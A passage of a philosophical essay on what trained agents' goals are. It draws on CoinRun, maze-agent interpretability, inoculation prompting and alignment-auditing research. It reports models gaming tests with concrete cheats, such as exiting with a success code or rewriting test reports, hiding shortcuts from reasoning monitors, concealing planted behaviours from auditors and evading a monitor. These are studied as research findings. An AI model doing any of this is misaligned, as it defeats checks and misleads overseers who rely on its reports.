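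Neander's theory assigns content according to the features that the agent responds to. The critic's estimates rose near the end of the level and did not change with the coin, so on her theory they are about the end of the level, perhaps the wall. On that reading, the critic represents the bare wall correctly, even though no reward follows. Applying a theory of sensory states to an estimate of reward is already a stretch. The actor is a harder case because it ran through the wall, and there may be no object in the picture that its tendency to move right is about.

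The theories also disagree about what went wrong in the experiment. A follower of Millikan could say that the agent still has the coin as its goal but is wrong about where the coin is. A follower of Neander would say that the agent makes no such mistake, and that training gave it a response to something else. Langosco and colleagues implicitly side with the second view when they say that the agent pursues the wrong goal.

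Their choice is reasonable if we want to predict behaviour. The agent passes a coin in full view, so to explain its movements by a desire for the coin, we would have to add a false belief that the coin is further on, for which there is no other evidence. Pietroski's kimu posed a similar problem for Millikan. Training strengthened the agent's habit of running right because doing so led to the coin, but it is the habit that explains where the agent goes now.

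Millikan's reading does give a standard for judging the agent, and by that standard running to a bare wall is a failure. But the standard comes from the scoring program, as it did for the two engineers' networks. If the program had rewarded reaching the end, the same run would be a success on Millikan's theory.

### What a separating case establishes

A separating case establishes how an agent is disposed to behave. When the coin and the end of the level are in different places, this agent tends to run to the end, and repeating the test in many levels shows how strong the tendency is. The network has this tendency however we describe its goal.

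Each test rules out some descriptions of the agent's goal but leaves finer ones open, so the tests do not show that the goal is to reach the end of the level. Moving the coin separated it from the end of the level, and the permeable wall then separated touching the wall from moving right. But the CoinRun agent always starts at the left, so moving right still coincides with moving away from the start. An experimenter could separate these two by starting the agent in the middle of a level, with open ground on both sides. The coloured lines show that the next pair of goals to separate may be one nobody has thought of, because the network does not process images as people do.

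Shah and colleagues define behaviour as consistent with a goal if it performs the corresponding task well in a given setting. This definition allows several goals to fit the same behaviour, and it doesn't require the network to represent any of them internally. It avoids the question of which goal the network really has. That is sensible for classifying failures, but it means that the same network can have different goals in different settings without any change in its parameters.

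The agent may also have no goal at all. Running right and jumping over obstacles could be a habit, which needs no sensitivity to where the moves lead. To tell the difference, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable an agent's path is if it was heading for some goal on a list with how probable it is if it was following a fixed rule that links what it sees to a move. They tried this on artificial paths through a grid. The method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path was goal-directed when it led reliably to the place where the goal used to be, but only 0.07 when it wandered at random until it met a memorized route.

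The result depends on which goals are on the list and how likely each one is to begin with. In this test, the list contained every accessible square, including the goal's old location. Langosco and colleagues admit that a useful list is hard to draw up for a complex environment, and that the calculation soon becomes impractical. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they also never specify how low an agent's reward must be to count as misgeneralization.

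Even without the calculation, the maze agent that went to the top right corner is a much better candidate for having a goal than the CoinRun agent. The maze agent had to find a different route through each new set of walls, sometimes by first moving away from the corner. A habit of going up and right would have left it stuck in dead ends. The CoinRun agent mostly had to keep going right.

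## When the words around a trained behaviour change what is learned

Experimenters had to move the coin in some training levels to teach the CoinRun agent to pursue it. Language models allow another method, because a training example can include a sentence about the behaviour it demonstrates. Fodor held that descriptions make no difference to selection, since a frog catches the same flies however a biologist describes its snap. His claim may not hold when the descriptions are part of the training data.

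### Spanish in capital letters

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, experimented with two traits that always occurred together. They rewrote the answers to short mathematics problems so that every answer was correct, in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (trained the already trained model further) on these answers. The model then answered unrelated requests in Spanish and in capitals, as one would expect.

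In another run, they kept the same questions and answers but added the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" to every example. They put it in the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, and removed it before testing. This model almost never answered in Spanish, but it still often wrote in capitals. A sentence about capitals had the opposite effect:

| Sentence added during training | Spanish in later answers | Capitals in later answers |
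|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes |
| "You always speak in Spanish." | almost never | often |
| "You always capitalize your responses." | yes | almost never |

Tan and colleagues call the method inoculation prompting, because asking for a trait during training keeps the model from showing it afterwards. Spanish and capitals were coextensive in the training answers, as flies and small dark moving things are in Fodor's pond. The model learned to give English answers in capitals, although no training example contained one.

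The separation was imperfect in GPT-4.1, where the sentence about Spanish also weakened the habit of using capitals. This did not happen in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model with public weights.

The method also worked when the traits never occurred together. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a set of answers, half of them in Spanish and half in French, and it then used Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and French about 40 per cent. When they added the sentence about Spanish to the Spanish half only, the model reliably answered in French.

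Inoculation can limit more worrying side effects too. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code often start giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples, and the malicious answers almost disappeared. The models still wrote insecure code, even without the added sentence.

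### Why asking for a trait reduces the learning

Tan and colleagues suggest that the added sentence makes the trait less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model's general behaviour. A network with two parameters shows how this could work. Let *b* be its general tendency to answer in Spanish and *w* the effect of the added sentence:

P(Spanish) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + wx))

where *x* is 1 if the sentence is present and 0 if it is absent. Suppose that *b* starts at −4.6, which gives a 1 per cent chance of Spanish without the sentence. Every training answer is in Spanish, and the usual loss then changes *b* in proportion to 1 − P(Spanish). Without the sentence, this is 0.99. If the network already obeys the sentence, with *w* at 9.2, the chance of Spanish is 99 per cent before training begins, and the first change to *b* is only about a hundredth as large. When the sentence is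 present, *b* and *w* also change by equal amounts, so *w* takes half of what there is to learn.

Suppose that training stops when the chance of Spanish in the training situation reaches 99.9 per cent:

| Sentence in training | Final b | Final w | Chance of Spanish without the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | none | 99.9% |
| One with no effect at first (w = 0) | 1.15 | 5.75 | 76% |
| One that the network already obeys (w = 9.2) | −3.45 | 10.35 | 3% |

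A sentence about Spanish has no initial effect on capitals, so similar parameters for capitals would end up as in the middle row. This might explain why GPT-4.1 learned capitals less fully, but it doesn't explain the result for Qwen.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) generalises this reasoning. What training has to teach can be measured by the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the feedback favours for an answer to the probability that the model already gives it. If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.01, the logarithm is about 4.4. If an instruction raises the model's own probability to 0.5, the logarithm falls to about 0.5, which leaves little for training to teach through a general change in the model's behaviour.

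This explanation is deflationary because it doesn't require the model to understand the sentence as a comment on its training. The sentence only has to make the answers more probable. Tan and colleagues found support for this when they compared two almost identically worded sentences for the insecure-code model. The sentence that mentioned that the model's code often has a subtle error prevented emergent misalignment, but the one that mentioned only that users often ask for code did not.

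Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, measured how strongly various instructions brought out an unwanted behaviour before training, and how well the same instructions later inoculated against it. The correlations between the two measures ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 across four settings, but there were exceptions. Three instructions made a model very sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them too readily, but did not inoculate well. In another setting, an example in the prompt brought out no cheating but still worked as an inoculation. So surprise probably explains much of the effect, but not all of it.

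The explanation also predicts that the method should fail when a model refuses the instruction, as models often do with harmful requests, because a refused instruction does not make the behaviour more probable. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its instructions often failed to bring out bad medical advice or broader misconduct, possibly because the model refused them. Asking the model to play "a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better.

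### Descriptions as inputs

These results do not refute Fodor. He was discussing descriptions that have no effect on the process they describe, such as a biologist's description of a frog. But a sentence in the system prompt is part of the network's input, so adding it changes the training situation, just as adding a plant to the frog's pond would change the frog's environment.

The sentence didn't separate the two traits in the training data either. In the run with "You always speak in Spanish", the Spanish answers and the answers in capitals were the same answers, and the sentence accompanied all of them. It affected the two traits differently because earlier training had taught the model to respond to that sentence with Spanish and not with capitals. This is a kind of inductive bias that a trainer can use deliberately.

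Tan and colleagues showed that the connection need not come from the ordinary meaning of the words. They first trained Qwen to answer in capitals after "You are Alice" and in Spanish after "You are Bob". Then they trained it on capitalized Spanish answers, with one of these sentences in every example. "You are Bob" limited how much the model learned to answer in Spanish about as well as the explicit instruction did, though the sentence doesn't mention language. "You are Alice" was much less effective at limiting capitals, so a learned association does not always work.

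A trainer can change which of two coextensive traits a model acquires without changing any of the answers it learns to give, and without including any case in which the traits would lead to different answers. The trained answers therefore don't determine by themselves which trait the model acquires. The trainer has more ways of acting on her intention than a breeder like Fodor's Granny, because the network already responds to her language.

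### The trait can return with the words

In the two-parameter example, inoculation left *b* low but raised *w*, so what the network learned depended on the sentence. Experiments with language models have found the same thing, with a complication.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 questions whose answers fitted Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. All 90 questions included a request for the same unusual answer format. When the researchers asked the resulting models for their names using this format, 31 per cent of the answers included "Hitler". They then trained ten more models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of these gave the name in at most 1 per cent of answers when the instruction was absent, but the models gave it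 almost every time when the instruction was present.

An instruction about unexpected characters does not mention Hitler, so it can hardly have made those answers likely before training. Most of its connection with them must have formed during training, as with the sentence in the middle row of the table. So the instruction making the answers less surprising at the start can't be the whole explanation in this case.

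However, other instructions also brought the name back, including "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which has the opposite meaning. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never gave the name and others gave it in 90 per cent of answers, though they differed only in their random seeds. The models seem to have linked the trait to the instruction's wording more than to what it required. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar result with an invented marker in place of an ordinary word. Instructions that negated the original one often still brought out the misconduct, although this too varied widely between seeds.

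Dubiński and colleagues also tested the deflationary explanation more directly. They instructed GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, discarded any answers that contained a word beginning with "a", and fine-tuned the model on the rest under the same instruction. The filter gave the model something to learn, but the instruction had already led it to give obviously wrong answers, so training should have had little to correct. Under that instruction, the trained model still gave misaligned answers to about 12 per cent of unrelated questions, compared with about 22 per cent when another model had written the trivia answers. Making the behaviour less surprising therefore removed only about half of the side effect.

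One remedy is to teach the model when the instruction does not apply. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) adds the instruction only to examples that contain the unwanted trait. It pairs clean examples with neutral prompts, unrelated statements and negations of the instruction, and finds that this narrows the range of prompts that bring the trait back. The clean examples are ordinary separating cases, so this remedy gives up part of what made inoculation remarkable.

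### Permission to cheat

Inoculation matters most to developers when they can't easily remove a bad behaviour from training, as with reward hacking. A model hacks its reward when it exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined what else a model learns when training rewards this behaviour.

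In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in its prompt or in invented documents added to its training data. They then trained it by reward on tasks where the cheats worked. One cheat ended the program with a success code before the tests could fail, and another rewrote the test report to read "passed". Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in tests unrelated to the programming tasks.

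When the prompt stated that reward hacking was acceptable, the models still learned to cheat, but their misconduct elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has since used such prompts in training Claude.

When a model is rewarded for cheating, we can describe its behaviour as doing whatever passes the tests or as defying the people who set the task. Both descriptions fit if the prompt forbids cheating or never mentions it. If the prompt permits cheating, a model that cheats defies nobody, so the reward no longer favours defiance. On this interpretation, the permission changes what kind of act the model learns to perform. On the deflationary interpretation, the permission makes cheating more likely from the start, so training changes the model less. The study's results do not show which interpretation is right. The comparison is also less controlled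 than the one with Spanish and capitals, because a model that learns by reward produces its own answers, and a different prompt may change them.

Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated much of the study with publicly available models. Most of these learned to cheat, but the cheating spread unevenly to other misconduct. One of the worst models misbehaved in 65 per cent of trials in the Frame Colleague test, but in no more than 5.5 per cent in each of three other tests. When the researchers tried different prompts, asking the model to hack produced the most misconduct on average, which appears to contradict Anthropic's result. But a reader of the post pointed out that most of the rates were low and the error bars wide, and Golechha and colleagues agreed that it was hard to conclude much from these experiments.

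They also noticed that some models cheated while their written reasoning described an honest attempt. This happened more often when training penalized the model for moving far from its starting behaviour. A model's behaviour can therefore change separately from its written account of that behaviour.

### A penalty with two ways to avoid it

In the inoculation experiments, the trainer wrote the descriptions. A model that reasons in words before answering also writes its own, and training can change those directly.

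Google encountered this problem while preparing its model Gemini 4 Argon, whose safety work Dragan and Popa (2026) present in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one small training run, which was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A model could avoid such a penalty by not taking shortcuts or by not mentioning them. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

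| | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with shortcuts in the reasoning | fell by 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who read only the reasoning might have concluded that the penalty was working. If the features of the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. The penalty reduced the share of shortcuts that the model mentioned, but it still mentioned nearly two thirds of them.

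Google compared this with a similar run in which the scoring did not have access to the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty, and not reward training in general, caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts, although it comes from a single small comparison.

The two dispositions were never coextensive, because the model was already taking some shortcuts silently when training began. The run therefore included cases that separated them, and in those cases the penalty favoured the wrong disposition, because a silent shortcut could earn the task reward without incurring the penalty. More varied tasks would not have helped, just as more programs with subtle bugs would not have helped the developers whose engineer overlooked such bugs. By Sober's causal test, training selected for not mentioning shortcuts, because an otherwise identical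 shortcut escaped the penalty when the reasoning did not mention it.

Separating such pressures is harder when many act at once. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common and how much each contributes. With such a method, researchers could use measurements instead of arguments to determine some of what training selected for, at least for traits they can identify in a model's answers.

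### Policies that depend on a label

A few words can also determine where a trained behaviour appears. To show this, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on multiple-choice answers from two invented characters. Alice answers correctly when the question has the label "Distribution: A" and refuses when the label is "Distribution: B". Bob does the reverse. Each answer begins with the character's name. The training set contained 375 questions, each answered four times, once for every combination of character and label. After training, the model answered as each character about half the time.

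Barzdukas and colleagues then trained the model using only questions with label A, rewarding correct answers and ignoring the names. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on questions with label A rose from 40 to 63 per cent, close to the 65 per cent that Gemma had scored before any of this training. On the same questions with label B, its accuracy fell from 40 per cent to zero. Training on label B alone had the opposite result.

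The model could still answer, since the questions were identical. Its rewards were consistent with both "answer correctly" and "answer correctly after label A, and refuse after label B". The model learned the second, though a trainer would naturally expect the first. The earlier fine-tuning had provided only policies that refuse after one of the labels, and reward training selected the one that did better on A. In a larger version with six labels, training on three of them led the model to refuse questions with the other three.

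Barzdukas and colleagues also worked out what happens when two policies earn exactly the same reward. They treat the model as a mixture of fixed policies, each with a weight that gives the probability of using it. The weights depend on adjustable scores, and training changes each policy's score in proportion to

weight × (the policy's average reward − the mixture's average reward)

Suppose three policies have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and that in training the first two earn a reward of 1 and the third earns nothing. The mixture's average reward is 0.8, so the first policy's score rises in proportion to 0.10 and the second's to 0.06, while the third's falls in proportion to 0.16. The third policy gradually disappears, as expected. But the first policy's weight also grows relative to the second's, although both earn the same reward.

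In standard models of natural selection, if two kinds of frog leave equal numbers of offspring, selection against a third kind does not change the ratio between them. In this model of training, by contrast, whichever of two equally rewarded policies starts with the larger weight increases its lead, even if the two would act quite differently in situations that training never includes. Real networks need not be mixtures of fixed policies, and Barzdukas and colleagues built their network to resemble one. They present it as proof that success in training can fail to determine behaviour elsewhere in this way, not as an estimate of how often that happens.

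## What the network's mechanism can settle

The rewards in the corridor did not determine the goal, but the networks' parameters showed which networks would go for the coin. Perhaps a goal depends on how a system works now, regardless of how it came to work that way. On this view, even Swampman could have goals. Fodor held a similar view about content. He rejected natural selection as its source and looked instead at what causes a thought and how those causes depend on one another.

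### Asymmetric dependence

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor*, Fodor's remedy for the disjunction problem is that other things, such as a cat on a dark night, bring the concept of a dog to mind only because dogs do. If dogs did not have this effect, cats on dark nights would not either, but dogs would still have it even if the cats did not. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence. The concept is about the cause on which the others depend, and applying it to the others is a mistake.

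For the frog's signal to be about flies, pellets would have to cause it only because flies do, and not the other way round. We can test this by imagining some changes to the frog or its pond:

| Imagined change | Do flies cause the signal? | Do pellets? |
|---|---|---|
| Flies turn white | no | yes |
| Pellets turn white | yes | no |
| The eye stops responding to small dark moving things | no | no |

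The first row shows that pellets can cause the signal even if flies do not. Both effects depend on the eye's response to small dark moving things, and the eye would still respond to such things if flies or pellets changed colour. So when we apply Fodor's theory to the frog's present wiring, the signal is about small dark moving things, and a frog that swallows a pellet has not misperceived it. Neander reached the same conclusion by considering what the frog's eye evolved to respond to.

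Someone who thinks the signal is about flies could object that frogs would never have evolved to snap at pellets if there had been no flies to eat. That is probably true, but it is a fact about the frog's ancestors, so the objection relies on the history that this approach was meant to avoid.

### Putnam's objections

The philosopher Hilary Putnam tested Fodor's theory on words in *A Theory of Reference*. Cats cause people to say "cat", and so do pictures of cats. Putnam grants that if cats did not have this effect, pictures of cats probably wouldn't either, because the word would probably mean something else. But the theory also requires that cats would still cause people to say "cat" if pictures did not. If pictures lacked this effect because most people had no idea what cats look like, real cats would seldom make anyone say "cat" either, and the dependence would run both ways. Putnam allows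 that Fodor could reply that cats need only have the effect sometimes, and that they still would because a few biologists would recognise one.

This reply does not help with the word "soldier", which people also apply to impostors. If impostors stopped causing people to say "soldier", the most likely reason would be that the word had changed its meaning, and then real soldiers would stop causing it too. The dependence would run in only one direction if people could always spot an impostor, but Putnam thinks such a world is much less like ours than one where the word has changed its meaning.

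A word can also refer to things that never cause anyone to use it. Suppose somebody invents the word "superbillionaire" for a person with at least a hundred billion dollars, and the few people who qualify hide their wealth and avoid the word. Fodor could say that these people would cause others to use it if everyone knew the relevant facts, but which facts are relevant depends on what the word means. This objection matters for goals because an agent may have a goal it has never achieved or even encountered.

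Putnam complains more generally that such counterfactuals are unclear. If you asked most people what would happen if cats did not cause anyone to say "cat", they would want to know what situation you had in mind. If the answer is "one in which the word has a different meaning", the theory presupposes what it was supposed to explain.

With a network, an engineer can at least make the question precise by choosing a connection to cut. In the two-input unit that began with both weights at zero, the wall alone still produces an output of 0.8 after we cut the coin's connection, and the coin alone still produces 0.2 after we cut the wall's. Neither effect depends on the other, so asymmetric dependence does not pick out either the coin or the wall as the unit's content, even though the counterfactuals are clear.

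### Looking for the cheese inside a network

Researchers who look for a goal inside a network usually study its activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. Activations change with every input, while parameters stay fixed after training. If an agent has the goal of reaching cheese, some component's activations might track the cheese's position in the maze. But the rest of the network might not use that component, so the researchers also have to alter it while leaving the picture of the maze unchanged. If the agent uses the component to find cheese, changing its activations to represent cheese somewhere else should send the agent there.

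Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, tried this on a 3.5-million-parameter maze agent trained by Langosco and colleagues. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right five-by-five squares. They first tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was elsewhere and the agent had to choose between a path to the cheese and a path to the corner. It reached the cheese in 71 per cent of them, so always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71 per cent of the time. A statistical model that used three distances in the maze was right 82 per cent of the time. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when the straight-line distance to it was short, even after allowing for the length of the walk. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the situation affects which one it pursues.

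They then looked about halfway through the network, where there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly maps the maze. In eleven channels, the high values marked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these channels with ones recorded in a different maze, and checked whether the agent's most probable move changed at the point where the two paths divided. Across 200 mazes, it changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 per cent when it was in the same place. So the channels influence the agent mainly, though not only, by registering where the cheese is.

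Changing a single activation out of 32,768 was often enough to send the agent past the real cheese to the corresponding part of the maze, though this did not work for every location. Moving the real cheese to a square attracted the agent more strongly than editing all eleven channels did, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too.

Another experiment raises a doubt about whether these channels represent a goal. Mini and colleagues calculated the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. If the difference measured how much the agent wanted cheese, adding it should have made the agent more likely to head for it. The result makes more sense if the difference reflects the presence of cheese, and the researchers found that subtracting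 it often had the same effect as preventing the network from perceiving the cheese. They may therefore have found something more like a belief about where the cheese is than a desire to reach it. The desire, if there is one, would lie in how later parts of the network use this information.

The experiments help test Millikan's reading, on which an agent that runs past the cheese still wants it but is wrong about where it is. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze where the cheese was far from the corner, the agent ignored the cheese. The network seems able to register where the cheese is and still go elsewhere, which counts against the claim that the agent is wrong about the cheese's location.

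### Auditing a model with a planted behaviour

A language model's goals, if it has any, are harder to list than those of a network with an internal map of a maze that researchers can inspect. Researchers can test methods for finding them by planting something in a model and asking others to discover it. In 2025, teams of researchers audited a language model for an objective that its trainers had hidden. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to 56 models.

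They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a foreign power. Half the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, and another model judged whether any guess was right. The investigator had 16 attempts at each model with each set of tools:

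| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Having the model write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The most successful tools worked without looking inside the model. Tools that read or altered activations helped with some of the easier models, raising the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On the harder models, tools that had helped with easier ones often made the investigator do worse. The activations may still have contained useful information, since the investigator sometimes failed to use a tool or to draw the right conclusion from its output.

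Sheshadri and colleagues knew which behaviour they had tried to train into each model, and checked that the model showed it in a range of situations. But a model could have learned a slightly different behaviour that matched the intended one in all those situations, and an auditor would still have received credit for naming the intended one. The benchmark tests whether an auditor can find a behaviour as its trainers described it, which is easier than distinguishing that behaviour from a coextensive alternative.

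Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) present a newer method for translating activations into words in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They trained one copy of a model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. AI investigators with this tool audited a deliberately misaligned model better than those with other tools, and could succeed without seeing the data that had made it misaligned. The researchers used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so.

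The most recent of these studies, *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, October 2026), trained the investigator instead. Rosu and Wang first rewarded Claude Haiku 4.5 for how concerning its findings were, and it learned to manufacture alarming ones. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model and by including models with nothing to find. The trained investigator scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the more powerful Claude Opus 4.6, and it rarely reported problems in harmless models. Like the best tools in AuditBench, it questions a model, so it can discover how the model behaves but not which mechanism is responsible.

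### Where interpretability stands

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside networks, aimed for years to explain them completely by breaking them down into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Complete explanations have proved difficult, while translating activations into text has gone better. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. They are increasingly needed because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from complete explanations.

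Some researchers are more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most neurons, the small units that make up a network, even in very large models. An early image-recognition network had almost no understandable neurons in its last layer, but after some ordinary design improvements, at least 99 per cent were easy to interpret.

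Even if Cammarata's optimism is justified and researchers eventually understand every neuron, they would still have to determine what each neuron represents, and the frog example shows how hard that can be.

### From the goal to the component

Mini and colleagues call their eleven channels "cheese-tracking" because the high values appeared where the cheese was. But the cheese was also a patch of a certain colour, and reaching it ended the episode, so the channels could be tracking cheese, patches of that colour or places where episodes end. We asked which of several coextensive things the agent was after, and the same question arises about what a component represents. We can't answer it by looking at what the component's activations went with during training, because all these descriptions fitted the training mazes equally well.

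Experiments on the component can rule out some candidates without further training. When the researchers moved the cheese, the high values moved with it, so the channels do not simply mark the top right corner. Someone could add a patch of the same colour but a different shape and see whether the channels respond. With enough knowledge of the network, we could also trace the connections back to the pixels and work out which pictures would activate the channels, including pictures nobody has shown the network. Fodor accepted this kind of evidence for his marble filter.

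However, tracing the connections cannot separate things that look the same to the network. If a gold coin and a brass one produce identical pictures, they produce identical activations. Tracing also cannot determine whether a channel is about the cheese or about the pattern of pixels the cheese produces. Dretske raised this problem of near and far causes about bacteria.

We could instead look at what a component does to the rest of the network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, recommend looking at what a neuron contributes to a language model's output as well as what makes it active. One neuron they studied promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active does not mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron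 contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

This is a useful way to predict what a neuron will do, but it raises the same problem that Neander and Millikan disagree about in the case of the frog. We can arrive at different contents for a neuron depending on whether we look at its inputs or its effects, and we need a theory of content to choose between them.

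Translating activations into words does not avoid the problem either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train one copy of a model to describe an activation, and reward the description if a second copy can reconstruct the activation from it. If coins were always at the ends of levels in the training data, "near a coin" and "near the end" could allow equally good reconstructions. Both copies start with the model's existing grasp of English, which probably favours sensible descriptions, but the reward does not require the description to be correct. They acknowledge that the training does not explicitly encourage faithful explanations, and they used other methods to check important findings.

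If we knew how every part of the maze agent worked, we could predict its path through any maze without deciding whether a channel represents cheese or a coloured patch. A difficulty arises when someone finds a component, calls it the cheese component, and concludes from the name that the agent's goal is cheese.

### When both beliefs and goals are unknown

Smith and colleagues argued in late 2025 that even well-designed tests may leave a language model's beliefs and goals underdetermined. We usually explain an action by a belief and a desire, and if we know two of the three, we can often infer the third. We know roughly what animals want, such as food, safety and mates, so we can infer some of their beliefs from what they do. We may know neither the beliefs nor the goals of a language model, and many combinations of the two would explain the same action.

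Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications. Its training favoured applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have been trying to hide this, or it may just have acquired a habit of criticising certain applicants. They think the habit more likely, because the training was so narrow, but they say it would take further investigation to find out.

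Tests can also change the beliefs they are meant to hold fixed. When Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get the model to admit to being Gemini. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first instruction probably changed what the model believed about itself. If so, an experimenter who invents a situation to separate two of a model's goals may also change its beliefs, and its response could be due to its goals or to the changed beliefs. This is less of a problem when the test is moving a coin in a game.

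Evidence from inside the network can sometimes supply the missing belief, as the cheese channels did for the maze agent. But there may not always be a component to find. Smith and colleagues give the example of a chess program that chooses its moves by searching through possible continuations. It may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way so that another can attack. An opponent could learn to expect these attacks, even though they result from the search and nothing in the program represents them. Similarly, an agent might reliably seek out coins without any component that tracks them.

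Whether such an agent would have coins as its goal depends on what having a goal requires. Some philosophers think that an agent has a belief only if something inside it represents what it believes, and one could say the same about goals. On that view, the agent would not have the goal. Smith and colleagues instead hold that a system has a belief or a desire to the extent that attributing it helps us predict the system's behavior. For them, an internal representation may be enough for a belief but is not necessary, so the agent could have coins as its goal even if a complete search of its mechanism found nothing that represented coins.

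## Whether there must be one right answer

If a goal is whatever helps us predict a system, two descriptions that predict equally well may both be acceptable, and there may be nothing more to find out. Several philosophers have said something like this about the frog, but they disagree about how widely the indeterminacy applies, and in particular about whether it applies to human thoughts.

### Two ways to accept Fodor's conclusion

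In *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett agreed with Fodor that natural selection provides no interpretation-free criterion for what the frog's states are really about, and replied, "But so what?" The Granny of the title is Fodor's imaginary grandmother, who speaks for common sense about the mind. She thinks the frog could believe one thing even if everything we could learn about its needs and way of life favoured another. Dennett denies that this is possible.

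Dennett still thinks some descriptions are better than others. We can identify large classes of error by weighing costs and benefits, as long as we ignore nitpickers. A nitpicker could insist that the frog cares only about patterns of stimulation in its own eyes. Dennett thinks nothing rules out or recommends this description, and that the same is ultimately true of such descriptions of people.

This is persuasive when the competing descriptions lead us to expect the same behaviour everywhere. The corridor networks are a harder case. If we argued from what training rewarded and penalised, we would assign them the same goal, although only one of them would follow the coin. Dennett could answer that a full survey has to include what each network would do when the coin moves. That seems right, but then we are relying on the networks' dispositions rather than on what training rewarded.

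The philosopher of biology Alex Rosenberg drew the more drastic conclusion that thoughts do not have definite contents. Fodor had reasoned that they do, that selection cannot supply those contents, and that they must therefore come from somewhere else. Rosenberg agrees about selection but argues that nothing else could supply them either. He argues that physics has no place for real purposes, and that natural selection, together with the trial and error by which animals learn, is the only process that can produce the appearance of purpose. He applies this to people as well as frogs, and holds that language makes our thoughts seem more definite than they are.

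Rosenberg defends Darwinism against Fodor by denying that it needs selection for traits at all. On his view, nature only removes what does badly enough, so a useless trait such as thumping survives if it does no harm. But "selected against" is as intensional as "selected for". If seals flee from dark bears on the snow, we can ask whether selection was against being dark or against standing out, and we would have to answer by the same causal reasoning as before. The argument about thought also has a gap. Even if all content comes from selection and learning, human beliefs work differently from the frog's signal, so a history that leaves the signal indefinite may not leave a belief indefinite.

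### What beliefs and desires add

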